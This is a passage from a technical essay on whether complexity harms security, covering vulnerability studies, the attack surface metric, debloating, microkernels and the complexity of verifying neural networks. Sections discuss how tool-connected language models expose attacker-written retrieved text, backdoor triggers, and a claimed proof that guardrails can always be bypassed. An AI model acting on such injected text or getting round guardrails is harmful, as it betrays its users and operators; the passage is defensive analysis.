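A long file usually has more branches than a short one, more edits and more people working on it. Statistical adjustment helps only if the analyst knows which of these factors affect the others. Each edit may introduce a flaw, so frequent editing, or churn, may itself cause flaws. But complex code may also need more repairs, and if complexity causes flaws partly through churn, adjusting for churn would hide part of complexity's effect. Age can bias the comparison in either direction, because people have had longer both to find and to remove the flaws in old code.

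The hardest confound to deal with is how much attention the code received, because a repair record lists only the vulnerabilities that somebody looked for, found and fixed. In one release of Firefox, only 13% of the files with known bugs had a known vulnerability, and nobody knows how many of the others had an undetected one.

A study of the Linux kernel shows how attention can shape the data. Linux has more than 14,000 configuration options, which let people build a kernel with only the features they need. Programmers mark optional code with lines that begin "#ifdef", and anyone editing that code has to keep several versions of the program in mind. In *Do #ifdefs Influence the Occurrence of Vulnerabilities?* (2016), Ferreira, Malik and colleagues suspected that this leads to mistakes. They extracted 233,903 functions, of which developers had changed 1,170 to fix vulnerabilities. The vulnerable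 functions had an average of 0.15 #ifdefs each, about three times the average of 0.049 in the other functions.

Ferreira and colleagues checked whether function length explained the result, since longer functions have more room for markers. Adding length to their statistical model reduced the coefficient for the markers by about 98%, which suggests that length did explain the result, though they concluded that it did not. Both values were so close to zero that the model provides little evidence either way. Their attempts at prediction also failed, as the models labelled functions safe 99% of the time.

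Ferreira and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that functions included in the kernel only when the builder switches on several options were less likely to be vulnerable. Vulnerable functions depended on 2.3 options on average, compared with 3.5 for safe ones. They suggest that code included in more kernels is more exposed, so people find more of its flaws. If so, some rarely used code may look safe only because few people have examined it.

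Each of these studies compares parts of one program, but Schneier's slogan is about whole systems, which are even harder to compare. The Linux study of 2011 counted 258 known vulnerabilities in three million lines of code, and the Vista study counted 66 in forty million. By these counts, Linux had about fifty times as many per line. But the two teams used different records and periods, and outsiders can read the source code of Linux but not of Windows. The ratio may reflect how people search for flaws and report them more than the quality of either system.

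### Measuring exposure

If exposure matters this much, it needs a measure of its own. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the best-known one, the attack surface metric. To apply it, an analyst makes three lists:

- the methods, which are the functions through which data enters or leaves the system;
- the channels, such as network connections, through which an attacker can reach it;
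- the untrusted data items, such as files that an attacker can write and the system later reads.

The analyst then gives every item two numbers. Damage potential *d* reflects how much harm an attacker could do through the item. For a method, it depends on the privileges with which the method runs. Effort *e* reflects the access rights an attacker must first acquire to use it. The attack surface is the sum of the ratios for each list, kept as three separate numbers:

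(Σ *d*/*e* over methods, Σ *d*/*e* over channels, Σ *d*/*e* over data items).

Suppose one method runs with an administrator's privileges (*d* = 5) and anyone can call it (*e* = 1), while another runs with ordinary privileges (*d* = 3) and only a logged-in user can call it (*e* = 3). The first adds 5 to the total for methods and the second adds 1. Closing the first would therefore improve security five times as much as closing the second, provided the analyst chose sensible numbers.

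Manadhata and Wing used the metric to compare two programs that serve files over a network, ProFTPD 1.2.10 and Wu-FTPD 2.6.2. ProFTPD had the smaller surface for methods, Wu-FTPD had the smaller one for data, and the two were equal on channels. The metric therefore gives no overall ranking, and an administrator has to decide which kind of exposure matters more on the machine in question.

They justified the metric with a formal model in which a larger surface allows more potential attacks, other things being equal. They also compared the metric's components with Microsoft's security bulletins and system administrators' opinions, and checked whether security patches tended to reduce the surface. These checks support the choice of what to count, but they do not establish that a system with twice the score will suffer twice as many attacks.

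The metric deliberately leaves out the code behind the entry points. Two servers with the same methods, channels and data files get the same score even if one has ten thousand lines of code and the other a million. *Beyond the Attack Surface* objects that systems are much more complicated than their surfaces. It proposes following the calls from each entry point into the program, using a version of PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, to simulate an attacker who moves from function to function. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) still builds on the metric's idea of dividing damage by effort, and produces a single score between 0 and 1.

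### Taking complexity away

It is hard to separate cause from effect in records of past flaws. Removing some complexity and seeing whether security improves is more informative. Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, gives reason to expect that it would. According to Ferreira and colleagues, the flaw was in a feature that was on by default but few users needed. Anyone who had built the library without that feature would have been safe from Heartbleed.

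Linux users can tailor a kernel in the same way, by switching options off. Debloating tools try to automate this for programs without such options. The file-transfer tool cURL, for instance, handles 23 protocols, but most people need only a few.

Many developers of these tools measured success by counting gadgets. A gadget is a short run of machine instructions, already present in a program, that ends by jumping somewhere else. Modern systems often stop attackers from running their own code, so an attacker who has used a bug to take control of a program chains gadgets together instead. Fewer gadgets should then give the attacker less to work with. Brown and Pande (2019), in *Is Less Really More?*, argued that the count is misleading, because an attacker needs only a few gadgets of the right kinds.

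They also showed that removing code can create new gadgets. Deleting eight lines from one function in cURL's library simplified the function's control flow, so the compiler merged three blocks of instructions into one and reordered the instructions to run faster. This eliminated one gadget and introduced two. On common processors, an attacker can also start execution in the middle of an instruction, which makes the processor read the same bytes as different instructions. Even a small deletion can therefore produce unintended gadgets.

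Brown and Pande ran two debloating tools on 13 software packages, trimming four of them to three different degrees. The total number of gadgets, which are snippets of existing code that an attacker can chain together, fell every time. But new gadgets appeared at a high rate, and in a significant number of cases they gave the attacker a more useful set than before. A smaller program can therefore be worse on a measure that people had used as evidence of its safety. This does not show that trimming is harmful overall, since gadgets matter only once an attacker has found a way in, and removing code may also remove the way in.

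A later comparison by Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023), *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, had more discouraging results. It tested ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium or high complexity, the tools produced a passable result only 22% of the time. Across all programs, just 13% of attempts produced a version that still behaved correctly and withstood unusual inputs. The tools typically did not improve security by a significant amount.

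One reason is that somebody has to specify which behaviour to keep. Many tools have users do this by supplying test cases, and treat any code the tests don't run as unnecessary. Brown and colleagues point out that the tests must therefore exercise every rare case, error handler and security check. A check that rejects malicious input is easy to overlook because it does nothing visible in ordinary use. So the low success rate partly reflects how hard it is to remove complexity safely from an existing program, and is weaker evidence about programs that were simple from the start.

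Another approach keeps the code but makes less of it critical to security. In Linux, device drivers, file systems and network software run inside the kernel with full privileges, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole machine. With a microkernel such as seL4, they run as separate programs, each with only the access it needs. In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) examined what difference this would have made to the 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical by late 2017.

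They imagined a bug-free application that uses the network, storage and a display, running on a microkernel-based system with all the functions of Linux. For each vulnerability, two of them independently judged what an attacker could still do to this application, and the third settled disagreements. They had too little information to classify three of the vulnerabilities. They classified the other 112 as follows.

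| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Application unaffected | 33 | 29% |
| Application unaffected, provided the kernel is formally verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only deny a service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can read or alter some data, but not take over the system | 43 | 38% |
| No benefit | 5 | 4% |

A flaw in a driver for wireless devices is typical of the first row. A subtraction could give a negative result, which the driver treated as a very large amount of data to copy. An attacker could therefore overwrite the kernel's memory by sending a crafted packet. If the driver had run as a separate program, it could have damaged only itself. The last row includes a flaw in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver had access to hardware through which an attacker could replace the software that starts the phone and take control before any kernel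 was running.

Biggs and colleagues concluded that 96% of the vulnerabilities would no longer have been critical. That figure is best read as an upper estimate, because they compared a real system with an imaginary one and assumed that applications take precautions, such as encrypting their files, that few take today. They also left out any new flaws in the programs and interfaces that the redesign would require. The scores involve judgement too. For example, the text describes one file-system flaw as threatening only the availability of a service, while the results list it as also threatening the secrecy and integrity of data. Heiser, a co-author, also helped to develop seL4.

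Even after a generous discount, the effect is much larger than anything the debloating tools achieved, and the design doesn't reduce the total amount of code. The bug in the wireless driver remains, but the application's safety no longer depends on that driver. This supports the Orange Book's case for a small trusted base. A larger system may have more flaws, but how many of them can destroy it depends mainly on how its designers divided it.

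### The attack surface of a neural network

A neural network can gain parameters without increasing its attack surface, as the metric measures it. Suppose a company replaces an image classifier of one million parameters with one of a billion. Both have the same attack surface if the new network receives pictures and returns labels through the same function, adds no methods, channels or data items, and requires the same access rights for each existing one.

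Whether a larger picture increases the attack surface depends on how the analyst counts. The picture arrives through the same method, so on a strict count the surface stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives an attacker 3,072 numbers to adjust, and one of 224 by 224 pixels gives 150,528, so the surface grows about fiftyfold if each number counts as an untrusted data item. A network that accepts sound as well as pictures has a new entry point on any count.

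Connecting a language model to other systems enlarges the attack surface much more clearly. If the model retrieves web pages before it answers, every page it may read becomes an untrusted data item, and a person with no account on the service can write text that reaches the model. A tool, such as one that sends email or deletes files, adds a way for data to leave or for the model to change something outside itself. It also increases the damage an attacker could do through existing entry points. Suppose a model has three entry points, each with *d* = 1 and *e* = 1, for a total of 3. If a tool that deletes files raises the damage potential *d* of each to 5, the total rises to 15, not counting the tool itself. The operator can reduce the surface again without retraining the network, by withdrawing the tool or by limiting who can write the documents the model retrieves.

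As with ordinary software, the metric doesn't measure what lies behind the entry points, and this omission is more serious for networks. A vulnerability in Firefox has a location in the code, so developers can repair it and researchers can count vulnerabilities per line, but an adversarial input usually exploits the combined effect of many weights, so there is no single flawed parameter to count.

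## Worst-case theory of verifying programs and networks

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires. Its results apply to every possible verifier, whereas proof and repair records describe particular pieces of software. Most of these results concern the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size. They can rule out a method that is fast on every input, but they don't show how long it takes to verify the networks people use.

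### Deciding properties of programs

In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a tool that could always tell whether a program ever deletes a file could also tell whether any program *P* that never deletes files eventually finishes. We could write a second program that runs *P* and then deletes a file, and use the tool to check whether the second program ever deletes one, which happens only if *P* finishes. But Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes.

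The theorem rules out a tool that can verify every program, but people can still prove properties of a particular program, as the seL4 group did. It also doesn't set a size above which proof becomes impossible, so it offers little support for the ceiling claim.

A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a tool could examine every state the machine can reach. But the number of combined states multiplies with each added component, a problem engineers call state explosion. Ten components with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states, and an eleventh makes that 10³³.

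In this respect, a fixed feed-forward ReLU network, in which numbers pass through the layers once without loops, is easier to verify than a program. Every run takes the same number of steps. A network with *k* ReLUs has at most 2ᵏ combinations of on and off, and checking whether a given combination contains a bad input is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. A verifier that checks every combination will always reach an answer, even though the network accepts infinitely many inputs, but how long that takes is an open question.

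### A logical formula inside a network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a verifier for ReLU networks and argued that the problem it solves is NP-complete. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Such a problem is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for solving it would also yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

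The standard NP-complete question is 3-SAT. It concerns formulas made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. An example with four variables, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, also use, is

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or *b* or not *c*) and (not *b* or *c* or *d*).

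To turn this into a network, let each variable be an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause becomes one ReLU that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

- ReLU(1 − *a* − *b* − *c*)
- ReLU(*a* + *c* − *b* − 1)
- ReLU(*b* − *c* − *d*)

The second, for instance, outputs 1 only when *a* and *c* are true and *b* is false, the only combination that makes the second clause false.

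Fractional inputs would break this scheme. If every input is ½, all three ReLUs output 0, and the same would happen for an unsatisfiable formula. The network therefore needs a penalty for values between 0 and 1. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives one, *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Let *g* be the sum of the three clause outputs and the four penalties. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the inputs are a satisfying assignment. For example, *g* = 0 when *b* and *c* are true and *a* and *d* are false, but *g* = 1 when *a* and *c* are true and *b* and *d* are false, because the second clause fails.

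This becomes a question about local robustness if one label gets the score *g*, a second label gets the score 0, and ties go to the second. At the point where every input is ½, *g* is 2, so the network chooses the first label. A change of up to ½ in the L∞ norm can reach every input between 0 and 1, so the network is robust at that point with radius ½ if and only if the formula is unsatisfiable. A complete verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT fast. The translation needs only *c* + 2*v* ReLUs for *v* variables and *c* clauses, or 11 here.

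The other half of the proof must show that a counterexample is easy to check. Katz and colleagues proposed running the network on it, but Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the counterexample might take too many digits to write down. They instead used a list of which ReLUs are on, since a linear program can check whether any counterexample matches that list. They also found an error in the device Katz and colleagues had used to accept only inputs within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. For ε = 0.1, it also accepts 0.5. Sälzer and Lange repaired both problems, so the theorem holds.

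Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists, and deciding that none exists is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is always short, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most theorists expect, some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness. Better search could not help with those networks, because the proof itself would be too long to write.

### Which measure makes verification hard

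Most of the obvious ways to simplify the network leave the problem NP-hard (at least as hard as every question in NP). Sälzer and Lange proved this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose only weights and constants are zero, one positive number and one negative number. A fixed limit on the number of ReLUs does remove the hardness, because a verifier then has a fixed number of combinations to check. This supports counting unstable neurons, since only they add combinations.

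Very narrow networks can also be hard to verify. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) encodes a whole truth assignment in the base-4 digits of a single input, with 1 for true and 3 for false. True, false, true becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 0.453125 in decimal. A network only three units wide then extracts the digits one at a time and tests the clauses in turn, using depth in place of the many inputs in the earlier example.

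Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, show how these measures combine. For a network with *d* inputs and ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden and at most *n* units wide, a simple method lists every region in which the network is linear and checks each one. Its running time is roughly

*n*^((ℓ − 1)·*d*),

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. Take one hidden layer of 100 units and 5 inputs, which needs about 700 weights and constants. The formula gives 100⁵, or 10¹⁰. Widening the layer to 200 units brings the parameters to about 1,400 and multiplies the time by 32. Going from 5 inputs to 10 instead gives only about 1,200 parameters, but multiplies the time by ten billion. The parameter count is therefore a poor guide to this bound, in which width enters as the base and depth and input dimension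 as the exponent. For an image of 3,072 numbers the same formula gives 10⁶¹⁴⁴.

Froese and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case, assuming that 3-SAT requires exponential time. They start from the problem of choosing one person from each of *k* groups so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. Their network has one input per group, which encodes the choice from that group. For three groups, the network's highest possible output is 6 if a suitable choice exists and at most 5 if it does not. A much faster verifier for networks with few inputs would therefore solve the group problem faster than theorists think possible. The proof answers a question that *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had left open. For a single ReLU layer with few inputs, that paper had shown that a computer can efficiently check an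 easier property, whether two different inputs ever produce the same output.

The difficulty of verification depends on the property being checked as well as the network. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies several properties by their logical form. Robustness means that a condition holds for every input in a region. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave on every input that carries it, so a search for one asks whether *some* trigger works on *all* inputs. Wurm proved that, for triggers built from a finite alphabet, this question lies one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, the standard ranking of such problems by difficulty. Unless the hierarchy collapses, no reasonable number of robustness checks can answer it.

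Wurm's other main result is that verification is hard when the weights may vary within small ranges, as they might in a faulty memory chip. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which all the questions in earlier work were easy, because the unknown inputs are now multiplied by other unknowns instead of by constants. The difficulty of verifying the same network can therefore vary greatly with the guarantee wanted.

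Transformers are even harder to verify in theory. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer accepts any input. This is undecidable for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, so they lack the advantage that feed-forward networks have over programs. With fixed-precision numbers the problem becomes decidable, but in some settings it takes at least exponential time even on a nondeterministic machine. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that for fixed-precision transformers the problem requires exponential memory in the worst case. Unlike the results that rest on NP-completeness, this one needs no unproven assumption. The paper attributes the difficulty to compactness, because a small transformer can describe a set of texts for which the smallest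 equivalent finite-state machine is doubly exponentially larger. A deployed model reads a limited amount of text at limited precision, so a computer could in principle try every input, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

### Hard cases and ordinary cases

An NP-completeness proof needs only one family of hard examples, and trained networks may not resemble it. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive units. They still proved several properties, because the search could ignore many of the ReLUs. The networks have six hidden layers of 50 units and only five inputs, for which the formula from Froese and colleagues gives about 10⁵¹. That is far smaller than 10⁹⁰ but still too large to be feasible, so the formula also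 greatly overstates the work required.

Even networks built from the hardness proof can be easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a benchmark called SAT ReLU, which encodes 100 random 3-SAT formulas much as above, except that the penalties go to a separate output. The formulas have up to 100 variables, and half are satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100. Two others found a counterexample for every satisfiable formula but could not prove any of the rest unsatisfiable, an asymmetry one would expect from the theory. The benchmark's author wanted to catch bugs in verifiers, so he needed cases with known answers more than difficult ones, and good 3-SAT solvers can easily solve random formulas of this size. On several benchmarks made from trained image classifiers, no tool in the competition solved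 every case.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that hard examples remain hard when random noise of about 0.0005 is added to every weight and constant. By contrast, the simplex method, a classic algorithm for linear programs, is fast in practice because small changes to the input tend to remove its worst cases. The proof uses formulas that are either fully satisfiable or leave at least a tenth of their clauses false, and telling the two kinds apart is itself NP-hard. For *m* clauses, the network's highest output is at least *m*/60 above the threshold in one case and at least *m*/60 below it in the other. The combined effect of the noise also grows with *m*, but more slowly than this margin, so the chance that it changes the answer is at most *e*^(−*m*/8), or about 1 in 3,000 for 64 clauses.

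Therefore, no complete verifier can be fast on average over the noise for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-complete problems efficiently. Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training could still produce networks with some other structure that makes verification easier, and only measurements can show whether it does.

### The limits of cheap relaxations

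A verifier can avoid the exponential cost by giving up completeness. It usually does this with a convex relaxation, which replaces each unstable ReLU with a simpler shape that contains all its true behaviour. Any property the verifier proves for the relaxed network also holds for the original. But the relaxation allows some behaviour that the original network does not have, so the verifier can raise false alarms.

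The crudest version tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so this method gives an upper limit of 2, although the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation also tracks the input. It allows each ReLU any output from its true value up to a straight line joining the ends of its graph. The two lines are (*x* + 1)/2 and (1 − *x*)/2, which add up to 1, so the upper limit equals the true maximum.

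The triangle relaxation is not exact for a slightly more complex function, the larger of two numbers *x* and *y* between 0 and 1. A network can compute it as *y* + ReLU(*x* − *y*). The line above the ReLU is (*x* − *y* + 1)/2, so at *x* = *y* = 1 the relaxation allows an output of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2024) that no finite ReLU network can compute this function so that the triangle relaxation is exact on every box of inputs. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020), Baader and others had shown that even the crude method can come as close to exact as one likes for any continuous function, given a suitable network. The 2024 theorem therefore rules out only exactness, and leaves open how large a nearly exact network has to be and whether training would find it.

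Hadi Salman and colleagues measured how much this looseness matters in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that many existing verifiers were variations on one scheme, which relaxes each neuron separately. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the tightest version of that scheme exactly. On image classifiers, the largest changes they could prove harmless were still much smaller than the smallest changes that attacks had found to alter the classification. Faster computers or better approximations within this scheme would therefore help little.

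Verifiers can avoid that barrier by relaxing several neurons together, or by splitting the problem into cases, which brings back the exponential worst case. Yuhao Mao and colleagues later proved that relaxing neurons jointly is not enough by itself to make a verifier complete. Froese and colleagues proved a more general result, that it is NP-hard to approximate a ReLU network's maximum output within any constant factor. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, any relaxation that is always fast must be very loose on some networks. The theorem does not imply that looseness grows with the number of parameters, and a large network trained to suit a relaxation could have tighter bounds than a small one that was not.

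### Why robustness may require size

Size is a burden in all these results. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke found a reason to want more of it. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), they asked how many parameters a network needs to fit its training examples smoothly, meaning with a small Lipschitz constant. With *n* examples of *d* numbers each, about *n* parameters are enough to fit them somehow. Bubeck and Sellke proved that a smooth fit needs on the order of *n* × *d*. More precisely, a network with *p* parameters that fits the examples has a Lipschitz constant *L* of at least about

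√(*n* · *d* / *p*),

leaving out constants and logarithms.

The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise and that the network fits them more closely than it could without memorising part of that noise. The network's parameters must not be enormous, and small changes in them must have limited effects on the output. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition.

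A rough count explains the formula. A smooth function is nearly constant across the inputs, so its chance of matching random noise on all *n* examples is only about *e*^(−*n*·*d*/*L*²). Adjusting *p* parameters gives roughly *e*^*p* noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if *p* is at least *n*·*d*/*L*², and rearranging gives the bound.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so *n* × *d* is about 154 million. If the images are scaled to a typical length of 1, a network with 1.5 million parameters that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. To have a Lipschitz constant of 1, the network needs around 154 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as it needs to fit the labels. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Real photographs vary in far fewer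 than 3,072 independent ways, and Bubeck and Sellke suggested using a smaller effective dimension for such data. With an effective dimension of 100, the estimate of 154 million parameters would fall to 5 million.

If a small Lipschitz constant stands for resistance to attack, this result counts against the flaw claim for networks, because small networks are the ones that have to be fragile. Later work narrows the conclusion. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2023), Yihan Wu, Heng Huang and Hongyang Zhang dropped the condition on the inputs and obtained a lower bound of about √(*n*/*p*). The factor *d* in the original result therefore depends on how the data are distributed. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023), Simone Bombari and colleagues examined two simplified kinds of network and found that one became robust once it had as many parameters as the law requires,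 while the other stayed fragile however many it had. Size can thus be necessary for robustness without being sufficient, and it may not even be necessary for a network that does not fit the noise in its training labels, since the theorem does not apply to it.

A network can also be smooth without being known to be smooth. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how, once a network's Lipschitz constant *L* is known, running the network once is enough to certify a prediction. In the L2 norm, the safe radius is at least the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2 · *L*. A gap of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.35 if *L* = 1, but only 0.035 if *L* = 10. Froese and colleagues proved that computing *L* for an arbitrary ReLU network is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer. A larger network may therefore be smooth enough to certify this way while nobody can establish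 that it is, unless its designers built a limit on *L* into its layers.

### An impossibility proof for guardrails

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails, the rules that block unacceptable prompts to an AI system, can be robust against every adversarial prompt. A journal published the paper in May 2026. The next month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev is a scientist, presented it as a mathematical proof that there will always be some prompt that makes a system disregard its rules.

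The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt and some large *n*, that no program of length *n* or less can print that prompt. One could then write a program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of such a statement, and then prints the prompt. This program would be shorter than *n*, because the only part that depends on *n* is the number itself, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits. But then it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot prove any such statement for large *n*, although infinitely many of them are true.

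This argument proves less than Vassilev concludes. The unprovable statement is about how far one can compress a prompt, and a guardrail does not need to know that to block the prompt. In the proof, the prompts come from the set that the policy already blocks. A system that refuses everything except a hundred approved questions has finite guardrails, and no cleverly worded prompt gets past them. A valid theorem would have to require that the system stay useful, but the proof has no such condition. The version for prompts of limited length has a further gap in one of its two cases, where the statement is false but Vassilev counts the checker's failure to prove it as an example of an unprovable truth.

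The conclusion may well still be true of useful chatbots. Vassilev cites a public competition in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, which is better evidence than the proof. But we can infer little about security from the existence of a failing prompt alone, because random search may never find it, as in Yudkowsky's calculation. An operator needs to know how much work it takes to find one, and Vassilev accepts this in practice. He told NIST that the goal is to make new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, through constant testing and updates. He also notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find exploits. It applies equally to a tiny chatbot and the largest model, and it contains no quantity that could show which is harder to attack.

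## Exact verification as networks grow

Worst-case theory does not establish how long it takes to verify the networks that people train in practice. To find out, researchers run complete verifiers on such networks and record which cases finish. They can also use these records to test which measure of complexity accounts for the time taken.

### Bounds first, then cases

The leading verifiers first use bound propagation to compute limits on the network's output over the whole input region. If these limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifiers split the problem into cases and compute tighter limits for each, a method called branch and bound.

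Two neurons are enough to show both stages. Take a classifier with one input *x* and two labels. Label A always scores 0.6, and label B scores

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5).

At *x* = 0 the score of B is 0, so the network answers A. To prove that the network is robust there with radius 1, a verifier must show that *y* stays below 0.6 for every *x* from −1 to 1. It does, because *y* never exceeds 0.5.

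Interval bound propagation, which tracks only each neuron's range, puts the first neuron between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. This gives *y* an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1, so the proof fails. That bound combines the first neuron's highest output with the second's lowest, but the first outputs 1 only at *x* = 1, where the second outputs 0.5.

Linear bound propagation avoids part of this error by expressing each limit in terms of *x*. As in the triangle relaxation, the first neuron never rises above the line (*x* + 1)/2. The second never falls below the line α(*x* − 0.5), for any slope α between 0 and 1. Therefore

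*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − α(*x* − 0.5).

With α = 0 the right-hand side can reach 1, which is no better than before, and with α = 1 it can reach 1.5. The best choice is α = 0.5, because the terms in *x* then cancel and leave 0.75, which is an improvement but still above 0.6.

The verifier now splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, *x* is at most 0, so the second neuron is also off and *y* = 0. If the first neuron is on, it outputs *x*, and choosing α = 1 for the second neuron gives *y* ≤ *x* − (*x* − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases *y* is below 0.6, so the property holds.

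Two unstable neurons have four combinations of on and off, but the verifier needed only two cases. One combination was impossible, and in the second case the bound was good enough without determining whether the other neuron was on or off. Verifiers for large networks depend on such savings to avoid checking all 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons. At a millisecond per case, checking them all would take 17 minutes for 20 unstable neurons, 35 years for 40 and 36 million years for 60. A processor that handles a thousand cases at once could check only about ten more unstable neurons in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand.

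### From days to seconds on the same networks

In 2017, Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on neural networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft system that advises pilots how to turn. Reluplex extended the simplex method to handle ReLUs, and it split a neuron into cases only when it had to. The full set has 45 networks and ten properties, which make 186 verification cases. The original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some cases never finished, according to Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition.

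Later tools switched to linear bound propagation, which runs quickly on graphics processors (GPUs) because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications. The most successful is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois. The α refers to slopes like the one in the example, which the tool tunes automatically for every unstable neuron. The β refers to a method for using the conditions from earlier splits when computing the bounds. In the example, the condition only shortened the range of *x*, but deep inside a network it constrains a sum that depends on many inputs.

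In 2026 three tools settled all 186 aircraft cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. α,β-CROWN usually took one to three seconds to prove a case and a third of a second to find a counterexample, though one of the harder proofs took 13 seconds. The networks have not changed since 2017, so better methods and faster hardware account for all of the improvement. However, networks this small provide little evidence about how verification time grows with network size.

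### What the 2026 competition measured

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, covers a much wider range of network sizes. A case consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related cases. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and 0 for a timeout, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

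These scores are a poor guide to how much the tools can verify. α,β-CROWN received the full 100 on one benchmark where it settled only 63% of the cases, because every other tool did worse. A case also counts as settled when a tool finds a counterexample, which shows that the network is fragile. α,β-CROWN received 100 on a set of traffic-sign classifiers by finding counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved any of the 45 robust.

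The main track of VNN-COMP in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 cases, and 13 tools took part. α,β-CROWN won, settling 3,164 cases (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of all the cases came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Excluding safeNLP, α,β-CROWN settled 91% of the cases. It had also won in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in that year's main track.

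The next table compares the top three tools on twelve of the benchmarks, ordered by number of inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Cases | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench (synthetic) | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
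| LSNC-ReLU (drone control) | 6 | 275 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| NN4Sys (databases, video) | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 100% | 94.8% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| ViT (photographs) | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% |
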